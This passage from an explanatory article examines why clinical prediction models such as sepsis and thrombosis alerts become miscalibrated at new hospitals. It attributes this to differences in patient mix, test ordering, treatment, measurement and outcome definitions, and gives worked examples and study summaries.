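*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes measuring how much the development and validation patients differ before interpreting a model's performance. An analyst pools the two sets of patients and fits a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts which set each patient came from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the two sets are nearly indistinguishable, and the validation has tested only whether the model works again on similar patients. A higher AUROC means that the validation has tested whether the model transfers to different patients. The analyst also compares the mean and standard deviation of the predicted log-odds between the two sets. A lower mean in the validation set suggests lower-risk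 patients, and a larger standard deviation suggests that patients will be easier to rank by risk.

Debray and colleagues developed a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, using data from 1,295 primary care patients. They then tested it on three other groups of patients.

| | Development | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
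| Event rate | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership model AUROC | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Patients in group 1 had much the same recorded characteristics as those in the development data, but fewer had a clot, so the predicted risks were too high. Lowering the model's intercept would correct most of this overestimation.

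Groups 2 and 3 show how misleading the event rate can be. In group 2 it was much lower than in the development data, so the label shift formula would have cut everyone's odds by almost half. But the patients also had fewer risk factors (46% had an abnormal D-dimer blood test, compared with 69% in the development data), and the model's predictions already reflected this. They were right on average, and the formula would have made them too low. In group 3 the event rate was almost the same as in the development data, so the formula would have barely changed the scores. Yet the real odds were about 1.9 times the predicted odds on average, which would make a predicted risk of 10% a real risk of roughly 17%.

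Debray and colleagues suspect that group 3 differed in ways the model did not record. Given only the recorded variables, this is concept shift, because patients with the same record had a higher risk in secondary care. They judged that the model transferred reasonably well to this group, although it needed recalibration. The miscalibration matters more than this judgment suggests for a doctor who uses a low predicted risk to rule out a clot without further tests. Group 3 also had the highest AUROC, because its patients varied more.

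The method needs patient-level data from the source hospital, which a target hospital often cannot get. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the predicted log-odds.

### Ovarian tumours and COVID-19 deaths

In *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020) tested six models on 4,905 patients at 17 centres. At oncology centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. This rate varied at least as much among oncology centres as between the two kinds of centre. In Athens, 12% of patients had a confirmed malignant tumour, compared with 44% at one centre in Milan. A correction based on the type of centre would therefore have been wrong for many centres.

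ADNEX, which includes the type of centre as a predictor, was among the best-calibrated models, but its calibration still varied between centres. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues suggest that the centres' tumours differed in ways the predictors missed and in the proportions that were benign, borderline, invasive and metastatic. Case mix also affected how well the models ranked patients by risk. Among the 1,958 women whom doctors initially monitored rather than operated on, about 2% had a malignant tumour and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 among all patients. Most of these masses probably looked benign, and the few malignant ones were mainly borderline tumours that are easy to mistake for benign ones. All the models overestimated risk in this group.

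*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* found much larger differences when it tested eight models on 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. The O:E ratio of one of them, the Wang clinical model, averaged 0.65 but could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 in a new group of patients. If the ratio applied equally at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 20% could mean a real risk of about 5% to 38%. Mean age in the model's 24 cohorts ranged from 45 to 71, but patient mix is unlikely to explain all of the variation, because treatments and admission policies were changing while these patients were admitted, between November 2019 and April 2021.

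The model's pooled calibration slope was 0.50, and the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran only from 0.34 to 0.66, so its predicted risks were likely to be too extreme almost anywhere. That points to a fault in the model, which its developers could reduce for all hospitals with a single correction that shrinks the predictions towards the average. No single correction would work for the O:E ratio, because lowering the risks enough for one hospital would make them far too low for another.

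Models tend to transfer better between hospitals with similar patients. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, developed models for cancer recurrence after liver surgery at six academic hospitals and tested them on patients from the other hospitals. Calibration was worse the more two hospitals differed in patient characteristics and outcomes, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Because the comparisons reuse the same six hospitals, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. They also required outcome data from both hospitals, which a hospital considering a new model may not yet have collected.

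## Differences in test ordering and treatment

Two hospitals with identical patients would still produce different records, because a record reflects what clinicians chose to do as well as how ill the patient was. For example, a lactate result exists only if someone ordered the test. A model can learn from the order as well as the result, and what it learns from the order depends on how readily doctors at the source hospital order that test.

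### From a clinician's suspicion to a risk score

Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has sepsis and orders a lactate test. The suspicion may rest on things nobody writes down, such as the patient's colour or a relative's worry, but the order enters the record and can reach the model in several ways. Developers may add a missingness indicator, a predictor that is 1 if the patient has a lactate result and 0 if not. They may include the number of tests or the hours since the last one. Or they may use only the results and replace missing ones with estimates, which is called imputation.

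Imputing missing results doesn't necessarily hide which tests were ordered. If developers replace every missing lactate with the average of the measured ones, say 2.31 mmol/L, a flexible model can learn that a value of exactly 2.31 usually means nobody ordered the test. More complex imputation methods can reveal the same information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, published in 2026, used a neural network to fill the gaps in a panel of 39 laboratory tests, and its prediction model could still partly recover which tests patients had received.

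In each case, the model learns how common sepsis is among the patients whom the source hospital's doctors chose to test. Suppose doctors at Hospital A order lactate only when they are worried, while Hospital B orders it for most patients on admission. Out of 1,000 patients at each:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | 200 | 800 |
| of whom have sepsis | 60 (30%) | 72 (9%) |
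| Lactate not ordered | 800 | 200 |
| of whom have sepsis | 16 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| All patients with sepsis | 76 (7.6%) | 76 (7.6%) |

A model developed at Hospital A, whose only predictor is whether lactate was ordered, predicts a risk of 30% for tested patients and 2% for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated there, but at Hospital B its average prediction is 24.4%, more than three times the true rate (O:E 0.31). A 20% threshold flags a fifth of patients at Hospital A, with a PPV of 30%, and four fifths at Hospital B, with a PPV of 9%. Sensitivity rises from 79% to 95%, but specificity falls from 85% to 21%. Net benefit falls from 0.025 to −0.110, so Hospital B would do better with no alert.

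The label shift formula doesn't correct for this difference, because the event rate is the same at both hospitals and the correction factor is therefore 1. This is concept shift by definition, since the same record corresponds to a 30% risk at one hospital and a 9% risk at the other, although the disease and the patients could be identical. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call this kind of difference a clinical presence shift, in which staff change what they measure and when, while the patients and their underlying risks stay the same.

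Lowering every patient's odds until the average prediction at Hospital B is right would give tested patients a predicted risk of 9.4% and untested patients a predicted risk of 0.5%, a quarter of their true 2% risk. A test order gives little information about a patient when the doctor tests almost everyone. Neither group at Hospital B has a risk as high as 20%, so a 20% threshold cannot work with this predictor there.

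Real models also use the lactate result and many other predictors, so they should fail less badly than this one. But a normal lactate also means something different at each hospital, because someone was worried about the patient at Hospital A, while usually nobody was at Hospital B.

### How much information an order carries

Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia in New York, grouped by the scale anaesthetists use to grade health before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe illness, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A developer who excludes patients with sparse records therefore excludes many of the healthier ones.

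*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), simply having the test ordered was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. An order usually indicated a higher risk of death, but it indicated a lower risk for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

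They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, timing, results or both improved on survival predictions from demographic data alone, and timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless a patient is ill. Whether the patient was in hospital at the time explained some of this pattern but not all.

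These models were deliberately simple, each using one kind of test, so they do not show that timing would still predict better than results in a model that combined all the tests. Lactate was one of the tests whose result predicted better than its timing, although adding the timing still improved the prediction. Agniel and colleagues did not try their models elsewhere, and they warn that a model built on such patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

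A model can learn hospital routines even when its developers give it no information about them. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York and tested it on 5,970 others. It detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same images, a network could identify the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). These details help predict fractures because staff send different patients to different departments and machines. A model that used only hospital-process variables predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

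To find out what the image model relied on, they compared the 207 test images that showed a fracture with fracture-free images from increasingly similar patients:

| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, order priority and other hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

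At 0.52, the model did no better than chance. It had been recognizing the kind of patient who tends to have a fracture, and the circumstances in which staff take that patient's X-ray, instead of the fracture itself. Some of the performance lost in the drop to 0.67 was legitimate, since age and falls are real risk factors. The further drop to 0.52 is more worrying for a hospital with different scanners and different rules for urgent orders. However, all the images came from one health system, and the experiment did not test a transfer.

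The problem is not inevitable. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with an Australian hip fracture model, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Its developers had twice as many images, a higher fracture rate and better labels. They also first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes much of what identifies the scanner. However, Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less severe.

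### Missing-data indicators at other hospitals

A missingness indicator, which records whether a test result is absent, may transfer less well between hospitals than a blood pressure reading because doctors at different hospitals can order tests for different reasons. The few studies of this have had mixed results.

In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) trained neural networks on 20,336 intensive care records from one American hospital system and tested them on 20,000 from another. When the networks used the record of a whole stay to determine whether the patient had developed sepsis, missingness indicators helped slightly at the new hospital. Average precision, a summary of PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.537 to 0.547. When the networks had to predict sepsis hour by hour, as an alert would, the indicators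 lowered the AUROC by 0.9%, with earlier detection but more false positives. The whole-stay task is easier because the record includes tests that doctors ordered after recognizing the sepsis.

The data came from a 2019 competition that withheld a third hospital system's records from entrants. Scores dropped substantially on those records, and more so for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none. The entries also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

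*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, October 2026) describes a much broader test, using three versions of a model that predicts deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The first version used each patient's latest measurements, the second added trends and variability, and the third also added how often and when staff took the measurements. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from one hospital and tested them on later patients there and on patients at 204 other hospitals.

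| AUROC | Same hospital, later (21,682 patients) | 204 other hospitals (43,878 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| With trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| With measurement timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in a patient's measurements were as useful at new hospitals as where the model was trained. The timing and frequency of measurements helped where the model was trained but made no clear difference at new hospitals. Adding them improved log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened, at 48% of the new hospitals, about the share expected by chance. When every hospital counted equally, the average effect was slightly harmful.

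Calibration across the 204 hospitals combined was good, with an intercept of 0.02 for the model that included timing and frequency. Individual hospitals could still be poorly calibrated, because opposite errors at a hospital that tests nearly everyone and one that tests hardly anyone would cancel out in the combined figure.

The result changed when Pike trained on the many hospitals instead of the one. The timing and frequency of tests improved predictions both at hospitals left out of the training data and at the original hospital. This held when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients, so the size of the data set does not explain the difference. Plausibly, a model trained on many ordering habits learns what they have in common. But Pike notes that the two data sets also differ in their patients and in how hospitals define variables.

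Pike also deleted measurements to imitate hospitals that monitor patients less closely. In models trained on complete records from many hospitals, using the timing and frequency of measurements hurt performance once three quarters of the measurements were gone, and hurt it more when the last 12 hours were missing. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit, so those records still contained the useful information, and the harm came from the mismatch between training and use. But the retrained model did worse on complete records. Staff do not skip measurements at random, so the effects in a real hospital could be larger or smaller.

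### Keeping or dropping order-based predictors

Many developers leave ordering patterns out of their models in the hope that the models will transfer better. Jeanselme and colleagues argue that this can make transfer worse. They trained models on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays at one Boston hospital and tested them on weekend patients, whose tests follow a different pattern. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on weekend patients. The difference in C-index (a version of the AUROC for survival times) between the two sets of models measures how much performance was lost in the transfer.

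A neural network that ignored ordering patterns lost 0.016. One that used missingness indicators and the time since the previous test lost 0.011, as did their own design, which also learns to predict which tests doctors will order next and when. The standard deviations were around 0.01, so the experiment cannot reliably distinguish these models. The results still count against the assumption that ignoring ordering patterns makes a model more robust. But comparing weekdays and weekends at one hospital is a mild test, since most policies and equipment are the same.

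Even without the indicators, the model needs a value for any test that nobody ordered. In the simulations of *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), models performed worse when the imputation method at validation differed from the one at development. Indicators helped in some cases where the reason for a missing value was informative. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) argues that developers should first decide how the model will handle missing data in live use and then choose their methods to match. A target hospital therefore needs the source hospital's rules for filling in missing values along with the model. If it fills in its own average lactate instead, an untested patient gets a different score than they would under the source hospital's rules.

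Another objection to order-based predictors, unrelated to transfer, is that an alert relying on a doctor's suspicion tends to arrive when the doctor is already suspicious. Badgeley and colleagues raise the related concern that a radiologist who adds a patient's age and recent fall to the model's score may count them twice, not realizing that the score already reflects them. They simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

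On this evidence, whether to keep order-based predictors should depend on where the model will run. A hospital that develops a model for its own use can reasonably keep them, provided it rechecks the model whenever ordering rules change. The case for dropping them is stronger when other hospitals will adopt a model developed at a single hospital. In Pike's data, they added 0.006 to the AUROC at the development hospital and no dependable gain elsewhere, while the lactate example shows how much they can damage a threshold. Developers with data from many hospitals have more reason to keep them. A target hospital can check for problems before it has any outcome data by comparing how often each hospital orders the tests that the model uses.

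### Treatments as predictors

Treatments raise the same problem as tests, since a prescription also reflects a clinician's judgment. A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as a predictor, as Epic's did, may partly be detecting that a doctor has already diagnosed an infection. But a treatment also changes the patient's risk, and a model that predicts outcomes from records mixes that change with the information the prescription carries about the clinician's judgment.

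Consider a hypothetical drug that halves the risk of a blood clot. Without it, the risk is 10% for the fifth of patients at high risk and 2% for the rest. The source hospital gives it only to the high-risk patients, so their risk falls to 5%. A model with the drug as its only predictor will learn that treated patients have a risk of 5% and untreated patients 2%, as if the drug caused clots. Two other hospitals with identical patients then adopt the model:

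| | Source hospital | Hospital that treats everyone | Hospital that treats no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Patients who have a clot | 2.6% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

The predictions are too high at the hospital that prevents the most clots and too low at the one that prevents none. Good data on each patient's underlying risk would reduce a model's reliance on the prescription, but could eliminate the problem only if they captured everything the doctors had considered.

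### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Treatments affect the outcome even when they are not among the model's predictors, so the model predicts risk under the care that patients received at the source hospital. If the target hospital treats high-risk patients more effectively, fewer of them will have the event, and the model will overestimate their risk even when its predictors describe them correctly.

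Better care over time can cause a model to overestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, which tested EuroSCORE, a model for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%, so the O:E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC showed no steady decline. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients. The mix of operations also changed, so treatment was probably not the only cause. A model could overestimate risk in the same way from its first day at a hospital with better aftercare than the source hospital.

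The model can also prompt treatment that makes its predictions wrong. Suppose that, without any alert, 40 of the 100 patients above a 20% threshold would have the event, as would 18 of the 900 below it. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the events among flagged patients. An evaluation would then find 20 events among the flagged patients and 18 among the rest. Because the alert prevented 20 events per 1,000 patients, the PPV falls from 40% to 20%, sensitivity from 69% to 53%, and the O:E ratio from 1 to 0.66. Net benefit falls from 0.025 to zero, which makes the alert look worthless.

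The same figures could come from a hospital where staff give this treatment anyway, without the alert. In that hospital, the lower risk is real and the alert adds less. Outcomes alone cannot distinguish the two situations, so the hospital also has to know who received treatment and whether staff had seen the score. If the alert is prompting the treatment but the hospital assumes staff would give it anyway, and lowers the scores to match the observed outcomes, some high-risk patients will drop below the threshold and lose the treatment that was keeping them well.

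## Differences in documentation, measurement and outcome definitions

Two hospitals can order the same tests for the same patients and still record the data differently. If they fill in a model's input fields differently, the same patient can get a different risk score at each hospital. The hospitals may also use different rules for deciding who had the event the model predicts. This doesn't change the scores, but it changes the outcomes staff use to judge them.

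### The same field at two hospitals

A creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, a measure of kidney function, is about 88 µmol/L. Confusing the two units produces an error large enough to spot easily, but a missing unit is harder to deal with. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues had to infer missing units when they standardized pooled American COVID-19 records, which contained more than 19,000 kinds of measurement (*Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*).

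Hospitals also have their own codes for laboratory tests, and someone has to match these to the model's inputs. Many hospitals first translate them into LOINC, an international system with more than 104,000 codes. Richesson, Campion and colleagues (2025), in *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*, sent a survey to 64 American research centres, and 19 replied. Fifteen estimated how many of their tests they had translated, with answers from 8% to 97%. Only three reported formal procedures for translation. Even after translation, the data stored under a code may not be what the model expects. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* describes German sites that stored text under codes meant for numbers, often to mark an invalid measurement.

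Nurses chart vital signs, oxygen and other observations in flowsheets, which are timed grids with a row for each item. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) treated a blank oxygen field as "room air" (no extra oxygen) when they set up a sepsis model at their hospitals. That works if nurses leave the field blank only for patients breathing room air. At a hospital where nurses sometimes skip the field for patients on oxygen, the same rule would make some very sick patients look healthier than they are. Note templates can similarly mislead models that use text. If a template inserts "no confusion" unless the doctor deletes it, the phrase may show only that nobody changed the default.

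Other fields depend on a clinician's judgment. One item in the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, is whether another diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism. Van Calster and colleagues report a kappa of 0.50 for agreement between clinicians on this item, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wynants, Timmerman and colleagues (2013), in *Screening for data clustering in multicenter studies*, measured how much the examining clinician affected 23 variables. Their data, on 2,407 women, came from the ovarian tumour study mentioned earlier, in which recorded use of hormonal therapy varied between the 40 clinicians. After allowing for tumour type, they calculated

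clinician's share of the variation = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between clinicians and σ² is the remaining variance between patients. The share was 2% for age but 20% for current use of hormonal therapy (90% confidence interval 11% to 31%). For a yes-or-no variable, σ² is about 3.29 on the log-odds scale, so a 20% share means a standard deviation of 0.9 between clinicians. If a typical clinician records hormonal therapy for 10% of patients, a clinician one standard deviation higher records it for about 22%, and one standard deviation lower for about 4%.

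Some of this variation was probably real. Three of the four clinicians with unusually high rates worked in Belgium and Sweden, where doctors prescribe hormonal therapy more often than in countries such as Italy. But the clinicians with high rates had given examples of hormonal therapy when asking patients about it, which may have prompted more patients to say yes. Almost half of the 40 clinicians had seen fewer than five patients, so the 20% figure is a rough estimate.

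### Offsets and random error

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, describe differences of this kind with a standard formula for measurement error. If X is the more precise measurement of a predictor and W is the less precise one, then

W = ψ + θX + ε

Here ψ is a constant offset, θ stretches or compresses the scale, and ε is random error with a mean of zero. A machine that always reads high by the same amount has a positive ψ. Self-reported weight may have a θ below 1, because heavier people tend to understate their weight by more.

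In a logistic regression, a constant measurement offset of ψ in a predictor with coefficient β adds β × ψ to every patient's predicted log-odds. If β is 0.5 and the target hospital's machine reads 0.4 units higher than the source hospital's, everyone's predicted log-odds rise by 0.2 and their predicted odds by 22%. A patient with a real risk of 17% then gets a predicted risk of 20% and triggers an alert at a 20% threshold. *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows that a constant error doesn't affect the AUROC, provided that the error is the same in patients with and without the event, so checking the AUROC won't reveal the problem.

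Random measurement error changes how much weight a predictor should have in a model. When a test is noisy, a very high result is partly due to chance, so a model fitted to noisy results gives them less weight. At a hospital with a more precise test, that weight is too small.

Suppose a blood marker averages 3 units in patients with the event and 2 in patients without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The event rate is 10%. The source hospital's test adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the values are normally distributed, the marker's correct coefficient is the difference between the two averages divided by the variance within each group. This is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the noisy test and 1/1 = 1 for a test without error. The target hospital has the error-free test but adopts the source hospital's model and its 20% threshold.

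| | Source hospital, noisy test | Target hospital, precise test, same model | Target hospital, precise test, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| PPV | 26% | 46% | 31% |
| Net benefit | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The better test ranks patients more accurately, but the hospital identifies fewer of the patients who have the event. A patient with a marker value of 4.1 has a predicted risk of 20% but an actual risk of 36%. Net benefit is slightly higher than at the source hospital, but only a little over half of what a refitted model would give.

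In simulations of single-predictor models by Luijken and colleagues, the average AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.745 when measurements were more precise in the new data and their scale and offset did not change, but the median calibration slope was 3.1. When measurements were less precise, the AUROC fell by the same amount and the slope was 0.38, which a hospital could easily mistake for a sign of overfitting. Models did better when they had a second predictor that was measured consistently, so a change to one test should matter less in a model with many inputs.

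### The same patients, measured in two ways

Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on real records in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*. They developed each model with one version of a predictor and applied it to the same patients with another version, so patient mix could not explain the results. The five comparisons below include a pregnancy model that uses the hormone hCG, an ovarian cancer model, and a model for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

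| Model developed with | Model applied with | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hCG in blood | hCG in urine | −0.70 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| hCG in urine | hCG in blood | 1.43 | 1.67 | +0.08 |
| hCG in blood, first test kit | hCG in blood, second test kit | 0.05 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Size of a tumour's solid part, capped at 50 mm | Same, without the cap | −0.44 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
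| Family history including second-degree relatives | First-degree relatives only | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.01 |

Switching from urine to blood hCG shows that a better measurement can make calibration worse. Blood hCG predicted the outcome better, and the AUROC rose, but the observed odds were on average about four times the predicted odds. The hCG data came from only 75 patients, and the 95% interval for the calibration intercept ran from 0.31 to 2.54 on the log-odds scale.

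The ovarian and Lynch syndrome datasets were much larger, with 5,914 and 19,866 patients respectively. A hospital that forgot to apply the 50 mm cap to the ovarian data would overestimate risk, and one that asked only about parents, siblings and children for the Lynch syndrome data would underestimate it. The AUROC barely changed in either case.

A target hospital should therefore measure predictors as the source hospital did, even if it has a better method, unless it is ready to refit or recalibrate the model. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) proposes a way to estimate the effect of unavoidable differences in advance, and illustrates it with body mass index in a model for diabetes risk.

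### When the outcome label changes

Few people would dispute whether a patient died in hospital, but developers have to write a rule to decide which past patients had a condition such as sepsis or delirium. The rule often depends on what staff ordered, measured or coded. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 delirium studies that together used at least ten assessment methods, some once a day and others more often. As a result, the reported incidence of delirium varied widely.

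A label that requires a test result depends on how often staff order the test. During a national shortage of blood culture bottles in 2024, many hospitals limited how many cultures staff could take. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* links such a restriction to a fall in detected bloodstream infections. A model tested during such a restriction could appear to overestimate risk even if just as many patients were infected as before.

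The use of billing codes as labels is part of a dispute over Epic's first sepsis model. These codes depend on what doctors document and what coders pick up. According to *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, German hospitals under-code sepsis, and their coding accuracy varies too much for the codes to be used to compare quality of care. Coding can also change over time within a hospital. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* compared codes with clinical data at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found that better documentation distorted the apparent trends in sepsis.

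Suppose that 800 of 10,000 patients have sepsis at each of two hospitals. The source hospital's label captures 75% of these cases and the target hospital's label captures 45%. Both miss cases at random, and neither has false positives. A model that is well calibrated to the source hospital's label predicts 600 cases at the target hospital, which records 360. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 0.60, even though the patients at the two hospitals are no different.

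The target hospital could easily mistake this for label shift, because its event rate is lower (3.6% instead of 6%) and its labelled patients have the same kinds of records. The label shift formula would reduce a score of 20% to 13%, and 12% of patients with that score get the label there, so the correction would seem to work. But if the hospital lowered its scores to match its labels and kept a 20% threshold, it would alert staff only to patients whose real risk of sepsis was at least about 44%, compared with 27% at the source hospital.

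### One sepsis model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition of sepsis. They used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, a set of decision trees that each health system trains on its own data. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. From March to August 2024 it scored adult patients every 15 minutes, without showing the scores to clinicians. The test covered 198,494 encounters, about two thirds of them emergency visits that ended without admission, and used three definitions:

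- Sepsis-3, common in research and the definition used to train the model, combines signs that doctors suspected infection, such as cultures or antibiotics, with organ dysfunction.
- SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting to Medicare, uses older criteria for inflammation together with organ dysfunction.
- Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction at the same time.

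| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| PPV at the Youden threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it was not trained on that definition. Its PPV was much lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many encounters met SEP-1. Calibration was poor under all three definitions, and even the smallest average error, 5 percentage points, was larger than the event rate.

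The Youden threshold for Sepsis-3 was 9 on the model's scale of 0 to 100. It flagged 21% of encounters, or about 42,000, and found 82% of the sepsis cases. If the hospitals kept this threshold but judged the alerts by SEP-1, the PPV would be at most 5.6%, even if all 2,366 SEP-1 cases were flagged. The table gives a PPV of 6.8% at the Youden threshold for SEP-1, so that threshold must be higher than 9. The threshold also varied with the patient group, and for Sepsis-3 it was 18 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

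The definition of sepsis also affects how different two hospitals appear. In these data, sepsis was 2.0 times as common at the academic hospitals as at the community hospitals under ASE, 1.7 times under Sepsis-3 and 1.2 times under SEP-1. A label shift correction from academic to community hospitals would therefore halve patients' predicted odds of sepsis under ASE but reduce them by about a sixth under SEP-1.

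Two hospitals that both say they use Sepsis-3 may still label sepsis differently, because each must turn the definition into computer code. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that small differences in how the definition was coded markedly changed how well models appeared to perform.

### Telling a changed label from a changed risk

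A target hospital can start by running the source hospital's labelling code on its own records. If the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio moves close to 1, differences between the two hospitals' labelling rules probably explain most of the miscalibration. This check won't reveal differences in ordering or coding, because the labels still depend on what staff ordered and wrote down.

Deaths can serve as another check because, as *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* points out, hospitals typically define in-hospital death the same way. If patients with scores of around 20% die equally often at both hospitals but fewer of them get the sepsis label at the target, the difference in sepsis rates more likely comes from the label. Differences in treatment can obscure this comparison.

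The most direct way to check a sepsis label is to have clinicians read a sample of charts. *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records* compared sepsis labels with clinicians' reviews of 490 patients in Hong Kong and found that labels based on clinical data were more accurate than those based on administrative data. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records to confirm that their code worked. A sample that size may be enough to catch a programming error, but it would include only about one case of sepsis. A hospital that wants to know how many cases its label misses should therefore choose charts by risk score.

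In the example with 800 sepsis cases, the target hospital might review 300 patients with scores near 20%, of whom 36 would have its sepsis label. If only the label differs from the source hospital's, reviewers should find about 80 cases. If the label is as complete as the source hospital's and the patients' risk is lower, they should find about 48. A sample of 300 is large enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the target hospital also needs to know that the source hospital's label captures 75% of cases, ideally from a similar review there.

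Reviewers should read charts with and without the label, blinded to both the label and the scores. Having the same people review both hospitals' charts also helps, because experts disagree. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven radiologists who looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Even careful reviewers will miss cases that left no trace in the chart, and a hospital that documents poorly will have more such cases.

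## Sepsis alert models at different hospitals

Sepsis alerts are vulnerable to every difference described so far. Researchers have tested two alert systems at enough hospitals to show how thresholds perform in practice: Epic's sepsis model, which has two versions, and Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed for its own patients.

### Epic's first model at the University of Michigan

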